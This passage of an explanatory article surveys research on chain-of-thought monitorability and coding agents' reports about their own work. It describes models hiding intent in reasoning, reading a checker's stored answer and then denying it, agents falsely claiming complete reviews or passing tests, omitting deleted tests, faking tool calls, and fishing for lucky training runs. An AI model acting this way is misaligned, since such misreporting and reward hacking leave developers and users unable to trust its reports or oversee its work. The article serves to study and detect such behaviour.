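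Sometimes the summary has been missing. JD42 reported a problem with one of OpenAI's summary settings in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. According to a reply in another forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes left out the summary, particularly when the developer had given it tools. Developers can easily see that a summary is missing, but they may not notice when one omits an important sentence, because it still looks complete.

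Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning. In the guide's example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The summary reads:

```
1071 = 2*462 + 147
462 = 3*147 + 21
147 = 7*21 + 0
GCD = 21
```

This is a correct use of Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly until the remainder is zero. But suppose the raw reasoning had begun with "the answer key says 21, so I only need to check it". A summariser might well keep the divisions as the key ideas and drop that first sentence. Every line of the summary would be true, but it would mislead a school assessing the model's arithmetic.

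A separate summariser has an advantage over the visible answer because its task is to describe the reasoning, whereas a good answer may be just "C". By Young's figures, summaries would need to keep only about 37 percent of the reasoning's mentions of hints to disclose them as often as the answers did. But no summary could reliably report hints that the reasoning left out.

### How well models summarise

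Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the underlying reasoning was more detailed than the companies' summaries. Any summary leaves out details, so what matters to the user is which ones are missing.

Research on summarising other material gives some indication of how well models summarise. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included very long documents, multimodal material and texts in many languages. Human raters ranked the human summary above a given model's summary 66 to 90 percent of the time.

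On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries for informativeness and faithfulness. For coherence, the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones. These differences aren't large, but they suggest that a model's summary can read better than a human's while being slightly less faithful to its source. A user who has only the summary can judge its coherence but can't tell what it left out.

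Reasoning may be harder to summarise than an ordinary document, because a model may try several approaches, abandon most of them and decide on an answer in one short sentence. Liu and colleagues didn't test this kind of text, and their main factual check wouldn't suit it. They compared claims with outside knowledge, so a writer could get credit for adding a true fact that wasn't in the source. A summary of reasoning would be inaccurate if it added a step the model never took, even a valid one.

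### Asking the model afterwards

A user who finds the reply too brief can ask the model how it reached its answer, but the software around the model determines whether it still has access to its earlier reasoning. For models released before GPT-5.6, OpenAI by default carries the earlier questions and replies into the next turn but leaves out the reasoning. If the user asks such a model to explain an answer of "C", it has the question and the "C" but no record of why it chose C, so its explanation has to be a reconstruction, even if it begins with "I chose C because".

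GPT-5.6 models keep the available reasoning from earlier turns by default if the developer's software passes it back. The model can then consult that reasoning, but Young's results show that the reply may still not disclose it. On several of Anthropic's newer models, a request to reproduce the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused, and the guide directs developers to the summary instead.

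## Training one model to reason and another to write the reply

When one model writes both the hidden reasoning and the reply, developers can try to keep it from hiding things in its reasoning by scoring only the reply during training. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) supports leaving the reasoning unscored, since it found that when training pushed too hard for innocent-looking chains of thought, models learned to hide their intent there and still cheated at a significant rate.

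But scoring only the reply can change the reasoning too, as Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. One of their remedies is to separate the two more completely, by having one model reason and another write the reply.

### How a penalty on the reply reaches the reasoning

The team first described the effect in a research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on a puzzle about finding the largest island of ones in a grid of zeros. The model submitted its answer by running a checking program, but the researchers had shifted the program's stored answer by a random amount, so an honest solution would fail. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer in the code or change the code.

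A judge model read the short explanation that accompanied each command and penalised any admission of reading the code, but it never saw the chain of thought. Early in training, the chain of thought included the observation that the stored answer was 7, so the correct answer must be 7. Later, it contained another attempt at the puzzle and no mention of the program.

The penalty also caused false statements in the replies. In most attempts, the model read the code and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't see it. Models trained without the penalty didn't do this.

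Drori and colleagues identify two causes. First, the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both the reasoning and the reply, so training that makes the reply less likely to mention the code can have the same effect on the reasoning. Second, the reply depends on the reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't mention the code, the reply probably won't either, so the attempt avoids the penalty and training reinforces that reasoning.

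Both causes appear in the formula for a simple kind of reinforcement learning called policy gradient, which the team set out in a discussion of the note. Each attempt changes the weights as follows:

```
change = (task + penalty) × (g_reasoning + g_reply)
```

Here `task` is the score for a correct answer, and `penalty` is zero or negative. `g_reasoning` is the adjustment that would make the same reasoning more likely, and `g_reply` is the adjustment that would make the same reply more likely after that reasoning.

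Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, two of which contain the penalty. The term `penalty × g_reasoning` directly makes the reasoning less likely when the reply that follows it is penalized. The term `penalty × g_reply` makes the penalized reply less likely, but it does so by changing weights that the model also uses to produce the reasoning.

Suppose a reply earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 point for admitting to reading the code. A correct attempt that mentions the code in both its reasoning and its reply scores 0, while a correct attempt that mentions it in neither scores 1. Training then favours the second attempt's reasoning, even though only the reply was scored.

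### Separate models and separate rewards

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed avoiding shared weights by using two models. One, the "mind", writes the reasoning, and the other, the "face", reads it and writes the reply. The term `penalty × g_reply` then changes only the face's weights.

The other remedy, which Drori and colleagues call reward targeting, removes `penalty × g_reasoning` from the update. With both remedies, the two models learn from different scores:

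```
change in mind = task × g_reasoning
change in face = (task + penalty) × g_reply
```

In the example, both attempts now earn the mind 1 point, so training no longer favours reasoning that leaves out the code.

Without reward targeting, training can still push the model that reasons (the "mind") to help the model that writes the reply (the "face") avoid penalties, even when the two are separate. In the research note, the team tested this on a puzzle about which objects set off a detector, with a penalty for writing "detector" in the reply. Separate models sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but the results varied widely between runs. The team took this as some evidence that the penalty was still affecting the mind through the reward.

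Running two models also takes more memory and time, because the computer has to hold both sets of weights and the face has to process all the reasoning before it can start writing. In the early tests, training with two models of the same size took 30 percent longer. The team estimated that the design would need at most twice the usual computation, and less with a smaller face.

### Results in three settings

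Drori and colleagues tested the remedies in three settings, all with versions of Qwen. They penalised something in the reply, then looked for the same thing in the reasoning without using that result in training. The total reward in this table combines the task score and the penalty, and the figures are approximate averages of ten runs:

| Setting and model | What the penalty targets | Total reward, penalty only | Found in reasoning, penalty only | Total reward, both remedies | Found in reasoning, both remedies |
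|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program, Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier" | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 85% |
| Checking program, Qwen3-8B | Talk of reading the code | 0.45 | 6% | 0.53 | 21% |
| Polynomials, Qwen-14B | The expanded derivative | High | Near 0% | 1.0 | 26% |
| Questions with hints, Qwen3-4B | Mention of the hint | High | Low | Near 0 | Similar to training with no penalty |

The first row shows the largest improvement, but that result depends on a single term. In the research note, a model penalised for writing "ground truth" often referred to "the answer" that the checking program expected. A reader of that reasoning would still have learned where the answer came from.

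The second row is better evidence because the judge looked for the admission in any wording. After training without a penalty, the reasoning contained the admission about 17 percent of the time. The remedies therefore undid the damage from the penalty, but they raised the rate only slightly above that 17 percent.

In the polynomial setting, the model had to factor a derivative. For example, the derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2) is 3x² − 3 when expanded, which factors into 3(x − 1)(x + 1). The model can use the product rule to find the same factors without first writing 3x² − 3. The researchers showed the model examples of the product rule and penalised it for writing the expanded form.

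A reader objected that the model wasn't necessarily hiding anything when the expanded form disappeared from its reasoning, because writing that form was itself the behaviour the researchers were looking for. The researchers agreed. This setting shows that a penalty on the reply can change how a model reasons, but not that the model conceals its method.

The hint setting doesn't have this problem, because the correct answer was random and the model could learn it only from the hint. With the penalty, the model still used the hint but mentioned it much less often. Using both remedies restored the mentions, but the total reward fell almost to zero. The models may have stopped giving the right answer, or the face may have kept mentioning the hint. Each remedy alone kept more of the reward but was less effective at keeping the hint in the reasoning.

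The paper's abstract calls the remedies a "Pareto improvement", meaning they improve either disclosure or performance without making the other worse. This is true of the first two settings but not the third.

### Whether larger models have the same problem

Critics of the research note pointed out that its set-up was artificial. Every success depended on cheating, which required little reasoning, and the researchers had designed the penalty to encourage concealment. One commenter expected the effect to be weaker in models that distinguish more sharply between their reasoning and their replies.

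Leading commercial models may not sharply separate reasoning from writing the reply. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models don't, and that ordinary training therefore shapes their reasoning considerably. Outsiders can't inspect this training.

Companies have also scored reasoning by accident. Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had scored some of the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful to monitors. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) calls it very plausible that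 training on replies affects the reasoning more than OpenAI's accident did. If so, developers can't protect the reasoning just by hiding it from the scorer.

The reasoning can also mislead when the reward doesn't penalise disclosure. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured replies that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it.

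In two other tasks, one reward favoured a single company's responses over equally good ones, and the other favoured code that passed some tests but failed others. Across all three tasks, a monitoring model that read the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the replies that exploited the faulty reward. Reward targeting doesn't remove these faults, because they are in the task score itself.

In Yan and Hewitt's remedy, a single model, the solver, both reasons and writes the reply. A second language model examines attempts that earned different rewards, infers what the reward favours, and adds a description of this to the solver's prompt during training. The solver's reasoning then discusses the real reward more openly. This raised two measures of how well a monitor could use the reasoning by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also uses one model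 and trains it so that its reasoning is more closely tied to its final output.

### Correct solutions that people struggle to check

A separate explainer could also help when the solver's reasoning is hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to answer school maths problems correctly, with no reward for clarity. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

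The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with the starting model's. The decline was greatest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to spot mistakes.

To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game with repeated rounds:

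1. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The next round's verifier trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions, so it has to learn to resist the sneaky prover's tricks.

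By the end of training, the helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model, and people could check its solutions just as easily. But it got only about 60 percent of answers correct, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A solution is legible if a reader can check it, and Kirchner and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from an account of how the model reasoned. The algebra tutor with the answer key would do well in their game, because its derivation of x = 5 is easy to check even though the tutor did not use it to find the answer.

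They suggested that a second model could avoid the tax by rewriting the solver's reasoning as a clear justification, leaving the solver free to reason in whatever way worked best. They also warned that training the reasoning itself to be legible might encourage a model to hide its intent. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found a related conflict within a single model. When it combined rewards for correctness and faithfulness, the two seemed to cancel out and the model learned little.

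### A fixed solver and a separate translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, to get correct answers, then froze it. They trained a translator from the same starting model to rewrite the solver's work so that it would convince a smaller verifier, without changing the solver's answer. A "sneaky" translator tried to convince the verifier of wrong answers.

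On 1,024 school maths problems, the solver got 57.0 percent right, and 56.9 percent of the translated solutions were correct. A model trained with Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game got 22.3 percent right. Separation almost eliminated the loss of accuracy in this comparison, which is one of the few to test a separated design directly against an unseparated one.

Separation alone may not explain the size of the gap. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The ordinary prover also did much worse than Kirchner's prover, which used stronger models and a somewhat different training method.

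Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8 percent of the translations met this definition. The prompt included the solver's answer, so the translator only had to copy it. The prompt also included an instruction to use exactly the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward did not depend on whether the translator followed it.

This measure can miss an omitted step, as one of their examples shows. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator listed yesterday's 42 and today's 126, then gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition.

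The sneaky translator listed the same two figures and the same calculations but gave the wrong answer, 126. Kim and Lee observed that translations generally became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

The translator also had to justify the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43 percent of the solver's answers on the test. In the mathematical version of the game, the translator's reward increases as its text becomes more convincing, even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier.

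The reward used in practice doesn't fully remove this incentive, because a convincing defence of a wrong answer could still score better than a weak one. The translator made four attempts at rewriting each solution. If the solver's answer was wrong, a rewrite that kept it lost 2 points when the verifier rated it no more convincing than average, and less than 2 points when the verifier rated it more convincing.

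### What the reply writer can still leave out or invent

Neither design rewards an accurate description of the solver's work. The translator's reward depends on keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. The face's reward depends on the task score and on avoiding whatever the developer penalises.

In Drori and colleagues' "verifier" test, the combined remedies made the reasoning much more open about the checking program than ordinary training did, but a user who saw only the reply would learn no more about it. The reasoning used the penalised word about 85 percent of the time, while the total reward of about 1.0 means that the replies almost never used it. Young found that single models leave out of their answers much of what their reasoning discloses, and a separate model that writes the reply can do the same.

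The face could also make a false statement. Even if the mind's reasoning includes the stored answer, 7, and the face can read it, the face can avoid the penalty by writing that it couldn't see the code. A smaller face might be worse at inventing elaborate stories, but it could tell this lie in one sentence.

Kokotajlo's proposal is mainly useful for detecting replies that disagree with the reasoning behind them. If the model that reasons has little incentive to hide anything, a developer can find these replies by comparing them with its reasoning. Users can't make that comparison when the company withholds the reasoning.

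A commenter on the research note described a version with a third model that would summarise the reasoning accurately while leaving out dangerous information. The face would still write the reply that users rate. Drori and colleagues' runs did not include such a summariser, so they don't show how well it would work.

A developer could also reward the face for matching the mind's reasoning, and not use that reward to update the mind. This would encourage the face to report what the mind wrote without adding an incentive for the mind to hide anything. But in the case of the checking program, this reward would conflict with the existing penalty, because an accurate reply would have to say that the model had read the code.

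## Coding agents and the reports they write about their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it often sends the developer a report listing the files it changed, the tests that passed and the bugs it fixed. The agent both does the work and writes the report, just as a reasoning model writes both its hidden reasoning and its reply. But users who can't see the agent's reasoning can still check its report against the log of its actions.

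Most of what the log records also appears in the agent's context while it works, so when a report misdescribes the work, the agent usually had the information needed to describe it accurately.

Three of the main studies draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects.

### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the agents' stated plans, the log of their 355,942 actions, and their final messages across 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. They sorted every planned, logged and reported action into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

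Suppose an agent plans to read some login code, edit it and run the tests. The log shows ten actions, six reads and four edits, and no test run. The agent reports, "I fixed the login code and ran the tests." The researchers' measure of omission is:

```
omission = 1 - (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)
```

The claim about the fix matches one of the edits, and the claim about the tests matches no action, so omission is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, which means that reports mentioned 9.4 percent of a session's actions on average.

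This measure counts everything a report leaves out, whether or not the reader would need it. It also depends heavily on length, because each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve test files" would count as a single edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Even an excellent summary of that length could be credited with at most 4 of the 59 actions, about 7 percent.

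The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. The lists' average match with the logs was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Incomplete reports are therefore normal, and an incomplete report is a very weak sign that the work went wrong.

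### Reports that drift towards the plan

In the login example, the false claim about the tests matches the agent's original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this tendency with a figure they call repair:

```
repair = share of the report's steps found in the plan, in order
         - share of the report's steps found in the log, in order
```

The report lists two steps, editing and testing. Both are in the plan, so the share of reported steps found in the plan is 1. Only the edit is in the log, so the share found in the log is 0.5. Repair is the difference, 0.5. A positive value means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the work.

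Repair had a median of zero across 2,327 sessions and was positive in 38.7 percent of them. It rose with divergence, the share of planned steps that are missing from the log or out of order (one in three in the example), with a correlation of 0.55. Median repair was negative when agents followed their plans exactly, but the reports of agents that departed most from their plans tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

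Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan must match the log too, so repair can't be above zero. The highest possible value of repair increases with divergence. Repair would therefore tend to rise somewhat even if agents ignored their plans when they wrote their reports. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect.

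The comparison also uses only the type of each action, so a report that names the wrong file can still match the log. An agent that relies on its plan to write the report isn't necessarily hiding anything, since a plan is a convenient outline for a summary.

### Why the study gives no rate of false claims

If a claim named a file or a command, simple rules could match it to the log. For most other claims, a language model decided whether any logged action supported them. Overall, this process classed 35.3 percent of claims as unsupported.

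The researchers then checked the model's verdicts on 99 claims by hand. The model had found support for 66 of the claims, but the human coder found support for only 36. In 37 cases the model accepted a claim that the human rejected, and in 7 cases the reverse happened. The model and the coder agreed 56 percent of the time, only a little more often than by chance.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3 percent. They think the true rate is probably higher, because the model was too lenient. The hand-coded claims can't be used for a better estimate, because the researchers sampled them from each verdict category rather than at random from all claims.

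One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project, but the log contained no command to create one. In most of the unsupported claims that the human reviewer found, the agent similarly reported an outcome without taking the action that would have produced it.

### Reviews that skip files

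*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested a narrower claim, that an agent opened every file it was supposed to review, which software can check more reliably. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's infrastructure settings, deciding whether a payments program is ready for release, checking a set of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from its backlog. Each task has at least 100 files and one to four planted defects.

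Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs with twelve models, even though a file counted as opened if the agent had seen just one line unique to it. Agents using the main models didn't have to skip files for lack of space, because all the files for a task fit into each of those models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the reader, either by falsely claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. The agents were instructed to report how they scoped the review, so an agent that did not mention a gap also failed to answer part of the request.

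The last three columns of this table cover only the incomplete runs:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

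When Grok's reports were misleading, they usually left out information, while the Claude models' misleading reports usually contained false statements. A benchmark that counted only false statements would have ranked Grok among the most honest models here, although its readers learned about the gap no more often than Fable's readers did.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

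These rates come from five deliberately demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The results therefore come from long, tedious reviews and may not apply to everyday coding.

### Requiring or forbidding subagents

A coding agent can give parts of a job to subagents, which return their results to the main agent. The main agent then reports on files that it may never have read, so the report is further removed from the work than when one agent does both. To test the effect of this separation, Smyth and colleagues ran six models on the same five tasks. Each model did each task 20 times with instructions to use subagents and 20 times with instructions not to, for a total of 1,200 runs.

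| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that falsely claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that didn't mention the gap | 20.2% | 43.5% |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 19.3% | 6.2% |

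Requiring subagents clearly improved the work. It also reduced the number of misleading reports, from about 276 to 183 out of 600, because more of the reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the main agent was much less likely to report this. False claims became somewhat less common, but omissions became more than twice as common.

The two groups of incomplete reviews aren't quite comparable. Agents with subagents opened more of the files, so their remaining gaps may have been smaller and easier to overlook. A main agent also may not know that a subagent skipped a file if the subagent's summary doesn't mention it (see the next section). Even then, the main agent could write that it hadn't checked whether every file had been opened.

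The change came mostly from the Claude models. Without subagents, the three GPT models already misled the reader in at least 93 percent of their incomplete reviews, so their rates could not rise much.

### What reports get wrong in ordinary use

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for SWE-chat sessions in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some claims belong to more than one category.

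| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still asked for 100. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without ruling out the others. |
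| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, which had in fact been closed and merged an hour before the fix existed. |

In many of these cases the agent did real work but then overstated what it had accomplished. One agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

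A similar mistake appears in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. In four of the six unsupported reports from one set of tasks, the agents vouched for code that had never been run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

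Once a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than six minutes. The shares in the table probably overrepresent mistakes that users can easily notice. For example, a user will discover that a plugin hangs, but may never find out that the agent's explanation for a repaired bug was a guess.

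To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues labelled 435 reports from sessions chosen at random, whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.2 percent).

### Why the rates range from 2 to 80 percent

Another study of SWE-chat produced a much lower figure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), Transluce, an organisation that studies AI agents, examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff. It found severe "overselling" of success in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of its staff's.

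The studies counted different things:

| Study | What the rate covers | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews in five demanding tasks | A false claim of completeness, or no mention of the gap | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews in those tasks | The same | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports from ordinary sessions | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
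| Zhang | Ordinary SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |

Yang and colleagues counted small errors, such as one agent's report that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. Transluce called a case severe only if the agent's behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

The judging instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* include both severe and non-severe cases. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. This was overselling but not severe, because the user could check the menu at a glance. In a severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen empty replies to an agent's questions, and the agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

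Transluce also had a second model argue against each severe verdict, and kept only the cases it could prove from the transcript alone. It found lies by omission harder to detect than false statements, because a judge has to search the whole transcript for something the agent should have mentioned but didn't. The 1.8 percent figure therefore probably leaves out some serious cases.

The 37 percent and 2 percent figures are compatible because unsupported claims seem to be common in ordinary reports, but few are both serious and easy to prove. The 80 percent figure applies only when an agent has left a long review unfinished and has to decide whether to admit it.

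### Research write-ups that leave out the luck

Agents also overstate their results in reports on research, where checking the work can take far more effort than reading the report. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen.

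After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, and Fable's technique brought no improvement. But both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, so the results they reported were inflated.

Reporting only the best score from several runs can make a useless technique look good. Suppose the technique has no effect, and scores across runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average. Readers can allow for this only if they know there were ten runs.

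Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed they had built on it.

Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Their main fault was omission, so checking each sentence against the log might have found little wrong.

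### Rewards for looking successful

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task. An agent that claims to have finished an easy task usually has. But finishing a long task takes much more effort than claiming to have finished it, and a grader who sees only a convincing report may not be able to tell whether the agent finished. Such a grader might even give a lower score to an agent that admits that it left part of the task undone.

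They offer another explanation, in which the graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported, training would never have distinguished finishing a task from claiming to finish it. An agent that had learned only to claim it had finished would behave perfectly until it met a harder task. Better graders would help in the first case, but in the second, developers would also need harder training tasks.

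Some evidence suggests that graders are at fault. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Yang and colleagues describe a model that predicted what software would do and learned to add assurances that its predictions were successful. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

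OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that, still misled the reader in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one. Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause directly. Doing so would require training otherwise identical agents under different graders.

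### Tying each claim to a logged action

The most direct remedy is to make an agent cite evidence for each claim. *TRACER* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions about images and other material. Each sentence of the answer comes with a record of the tool result that supports it, the relevant part of that result, and whether the sentence quotes it, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A coding agent held to the same rule would have to link "All tests pass" to a test run, and software could flag the claim if the link was missing.

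A claim about an outcome needs a link to a logged action that verifies it. For example, an agent that has edited the login code can say "I changed the login code", but it needs a later test to support "I fixed the login bug". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface could mark any outcome that no logged action has verified. Yang and colleagues would also have agents state which version they checked, under what conditions, and what they left unchecked. The agent with the plugin could have truthfully reported that the plugin started with a mock client and that no one had yet tried it with the real program.

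A detector can also check a report after the agent has written it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their four categories to compare a report with the earlier conversation and log. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their labelled reports, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

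One of the false alarms shows that someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. An agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

A link can also lead to a real action that doesn't support the claim. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors and filtered its output down to a line that ended "No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." But the program can print that line even when it finds errors. Putting the line next to the claim would help only a reader who knew this.

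The log also records which files an agent opened, but not how carefully it read them. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form and approved the proof. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. That was the only step without one, and a log of these runs would still show that the model had opened the file.

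Links from claims to actions also can't reveal omissions. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests and put a tick beside the entry. It had deleted one test that it couldn't convert, which it mentioned in its reasoning but not in the report. A link from the report to the sixteen tests it did convert would have been accurate but wouldn't have shown the deletion.

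To find the deleted test, a reviewer has to start from the log, and software can do some of this without a language model. OverclaimBench automatically counts the files an agent has opened, so a review tool could print "61 of 100 files opened" above the agent's report, whatever the agent wrote. Deciding which of 59 varied actions a developer would want to know about is much harder to automate.

All of this depends on a log that the agent can't change. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes a log in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so later changes can be detected. The design also separates an agent's claim that it has finished from the proof. In long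 jobs, evidence may pass through several summaries before it reaches the report, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes reliably tracing individual claims in such jobs as an open problem.

Developers could also use these checks in training, but an agent that loses points only for false claims can avoid penalties by reporting very little. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the report separately from the work, and testing the scorer on overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. The accurate report would list the six additions and the omission. They have not tested whether training on such scores would make agents report more accurately or only make them better at getting past the scorer.

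## Handoffs between agents: what is lost before the user sees anything

A coding agent that misreports its own work usually had the facts in its context, but when several agents share a job, the one that writes to the user may never have received them. For example, one agent might search a company's records, a second decide what to do, and a third write to the user. The second and third work from the text the previous agent passed on, not from the records.

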